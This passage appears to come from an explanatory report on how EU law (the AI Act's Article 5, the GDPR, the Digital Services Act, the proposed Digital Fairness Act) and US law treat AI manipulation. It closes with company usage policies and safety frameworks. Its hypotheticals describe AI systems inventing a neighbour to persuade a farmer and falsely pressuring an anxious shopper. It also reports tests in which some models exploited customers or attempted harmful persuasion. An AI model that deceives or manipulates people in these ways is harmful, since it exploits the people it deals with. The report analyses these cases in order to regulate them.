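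Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually too minor to count. In one of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover it because the health benefits outweigh the discomfort of quitting, though this reasoning does not address the objection that manipulation is disrespectful.

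Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator must again show distorted behaviour and significant harm. It does not have to show an impaired ability to decide, because the guidelines assume that these vulnerabilities already make informed decisions harder. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

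The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that both bans kept their original wording. The amendment added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

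### A farmer, a student and a shopper

Suppose a European planner runs a search like ECHO-MIMIC's, and the winning message tells a reluctant farmer about a successful neighbour who doesn't exist. The technique is deceptive even if nobody asked the program to lie, and it probably impairs the farmer's ability to make an informed decision. Whether the law forbids it then depends on whether the harm is significant. A loss of €600 a year from the new habitat probably isn't, but the harm probably is significant if a smallholder gives up so much land that the farm fails.

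Sending the same lie to more farmers may not bring it within the ban. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected matters, but the effect on each individual should also be significant. A lie that costs 10,000 farmers €600 each, or €6 million in total, might still be legal under Article 5.

A true report that six of nine neighbours have planted strips is harder to classify. The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and helpful to people who want to weigh the information. But they also cite a Court of Justice ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. If two of the six had since ploughed up their strips and the planner left that out, the omission might therefore be a deceptive technique, though the regulator would still have to show significant harm.

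A tailored energy-saving message like those in the Beijing trial would clearly fall outside the ban, because it is open about its purpose and harmless. The same system could break the law if it gave dangerous advice, such as telling a frail 85-year-old to turn off the heating in January. The guidelines give a similar example of a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities to push them into excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban covers that chatbot even if its provider did not intend the harm.

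Suppose an online shop's AI agent detects that a customer is anxious. It falsely says that phones like theirs often break within weeks and that a €150 insurance offer ends in ten minutes. This is deceptive and probably manipulative, but losing €150 is not significant harm for most people. Using the same method to sell a loan that the customer can't repay could well cause significant harm.

| Element | Invented neighbour | Energy-saving advice | Pressure on an anxious shopper |
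|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Yes | No, if open and accurate | Yes |
| Impaired decision | Probably | No | Probably |
| Significant harm | Only if the loss is serious | No, if the advice is safe | Only if the loss is serious |
| Listed vulnerability | Reluctance is not one | None needed | Anxiety only if it amounts to a disability |

### Why personality is not on the list

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't cover targeting people for personality traits, such as scoring high on neuroticism or tending to copy their neighbours. Under the guidelines, extreme poverty counts as a social or economic situation, and temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it.

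The distinction can be hard to apply. A long-term anxiety disorder may count as a disability, while an anxious temperament does not, yet the same message could exploit people with either. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, sales assistants exploited both anxious customers and customers who were short of money. Only being short of money comes close to a listed category, and being short for one month may not be enough.

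There is a reasonable case for leaving personality out of Article 5(1)(b). Traits vary by degree, so a regulator would have no obvious point at which to start treating one as a vulnerability. A system that exploits a trait can still break Article 5(1)(a), and the guidelines give personalised manipulation as an example. But under 5(1)(a) the regulator has to show an impaired decision, which Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require.

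### Too narrow or too vague

Critics can fairly say that the ban leaves out most of the manipulation people are likely to meet, such as a lie that costs someone only €50. The European Commission argues in its guidelines that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, and that other EU laws still apply to less harmful practices. Consumer law, for example, bans misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm, so it could protect the anxious shopper. It wouldn't protect the farmer, because he is running a business and dealing with a planner, not a shop.

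The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether to extend the list of bans. Most of the national governments at the relevant meeting saw no need. Just over 10% of the 547 people and organisations that answered a public consultation suggested new bans, but the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. It decided that the most harmful dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users) were already covered, and promised to monitor AI companions. It also rejected a proposed ban on AI-generated personas in political messaging, which might have covered accounts like those in the Reddit experiment.

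The other complaint is that companies can't tell what the law forbids. Kiefer notes in *AI Act in practice* that the Act contains many undefined legal terms. The guidelines explain "significant harm" through factors and examples but set no threshold for financial loss. They are also partly circular, because they treat compliance with other laws as one sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this is useful in practice, since a company that follows data protection and platform law has some evidence that it also complies with Article 5.

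Some vagueness is probably worth accepting. A precise list of forbidden tactics would be easier to follow but also easier to evade, while a general test can cover methods nobody has thought of yet. But regulators and courts have to clarify such a test by deciding cases, and enforcement began only in August 2026.

The complaint about narrowness is the stronger of the two, because more court decisions could clarify how much harm counts as significant but can't remove that requirement from the Act. Whether people have enough protection from less serious harm depends on the other laws the Commission mentions.

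### Rules on profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the automated use of personal data to predict someone's behaviour or preferences as profiling. Estimating a customer's Big Five scores from their messages would count. A company that does this needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell people what it does with their data. People can always refuse profiling for direct marketing.

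The GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Personality isn't one of them, although a profile that identified an anxiety disorder would contain health data. Meta excluded many of the GDPR's specially protected categories when it announced that it would base advertisements on chatbot conversations.

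A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice limits profiling more directly. According to the summary in the guidelines on Article 5, a large social network must get users' consent before using data about their activity outside the network to personalise advertisements. Matz and colleagues' Facebook campaigns relied on likes within the network, so this part of the ruling would not settle whether such a campaign would be lawful today.

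The Digital Services Act adds two bans for online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. They can't show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors, or use the specially protected categories to profile anyone for advertising. Advertisers can still target adults by extraversion if the platform has followed data protection law.

The rules for political advertising are much stricter. According to the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must have collected it from the people concerned and have their explicit consent. It is illegal to profile people using the specially protected categories or to target anyone at least a year below voting age. The advertisement must also disclose the targeting, including any use of AI. A campaign therefore couldn't legally guess voters' personalities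 from their old posts and send each of them a matching advertisement.

But these laws regulate the use of personal data, which added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' largest experiments. A campaign that stopped profiling people could still send everyone its best generic message and be almost as persuasive. The rules protect privacy and fairness more than they limit persuasion.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

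The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the main EU law on unfair sales practices and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply a year after the law came into force.

Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but only for platforms, whereas the new one would cover every business that sells to consumers online. It wouldn't require significant harm, so it could apply to the shop that pressured an anxious customer into buying €150 of insurance.

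The proposal also broadens vulnerability beyond age, disability and credulity to include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Someone who had just lost a job or a parent might qualify, but a permanently anxious temperament fits less well because it is neither a misfortune nor obviously a "circumstance".

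The proposal is more cautious on profiling. It would extend the Digital Services Act's two advertising bans to businesses that aren't platforms. In its impact assessment, the Commission had also favoured a ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't include it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Another article would ban harmful personalised prices based on profiling if the business knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

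The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to AI. It helps protect privacy, because a business would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. But a chatbot may infer from a customer's messages that they are desperate, and raise the price without any employee knowing. The law would need to specify whether the business counts as knowing what its software has inferred. Sibony and colleagues also leave open how well the proposal would protect consumers who deal with AI agents or face personalised prices.

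Before the proposal, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued that EU law did too little about unfair digital practices. The Commission largely accepts that argument in its proposal, which weakens its claim that other laws already deal with whatever the AI Act leaves out.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The nearest general rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The commission can call a practice unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

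The American test of "substantial injury" treats small losses differently from the AI Act's test of "significant harm". The commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so a false claim that cost 10,000 customers $150 each could qualify. It also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, whereas the AI Act explicitly covers psychological harm. The American rule is also limited to commerce, so it wouldn't generally apply to a government agency that misled farmers or a campaign that misled voters.

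Some states have their own rules. Since 2019, California has banned using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote.

### What AI companies forbid and test

The AI Act also affects companies that supply models to other businesses. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects them to build in safeguards against manipulation and to exclude banned practices in their terms of use. The companies' own usage policies tell customers what they may not do with a model, and their safety frameworks set out which capabilities they test for and what they do if a model becomes dangerous.

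Usage policies forbid more than Article 5 does. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans all political campaigning and the use of its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Google's policy bans deception such as impersonating people. The shop's agent would break OpenAI's rule whether the customer lost €15 or €15,000, and a personality trait could count as a vulnerability under that rule.

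These rules depend on the company noticing a breach, which is difficult when each message looks harmless. They also can't stop someone who runs an open-source model on their own computers.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have treated manipulation differently in their safety frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for it, meaning the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic set no threshold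 when it revised its policy in October 2024, saying it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments.

Google's threshold is much too high to cover ordinary nudges. A model that raised sales of phone insurance by two percentage points would not change behaviour substantially, and shopping is unlikely to count as a high-stakes context. The threshold is meant for uses such as swaying an election or a financial market. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes it as exploratory.

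Google tests on people whether its models can manipulate them harmfully, as in Akbulut and colleagues' studies of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four main areas of risk, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

The company decides for itself whether a model has reached that level. Google published version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

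Outside checks matter because models differ widely in whether they refuse to attempt harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. In August 2025, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even though the researchers used no tricks to get round its safeguards.

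Google had the most developed threshold for manipulation, but its model was the most willing to attempt harmful persuasion. These results are compatible because Google's threshold concerns how effective a model could be, while Kowal and colleagues tested whether it would try. A company can therefore set a careful limit on what its models are able to do and still sell one that will write propaganda on request. All three models are now about a year old, and their successors may behave differently.
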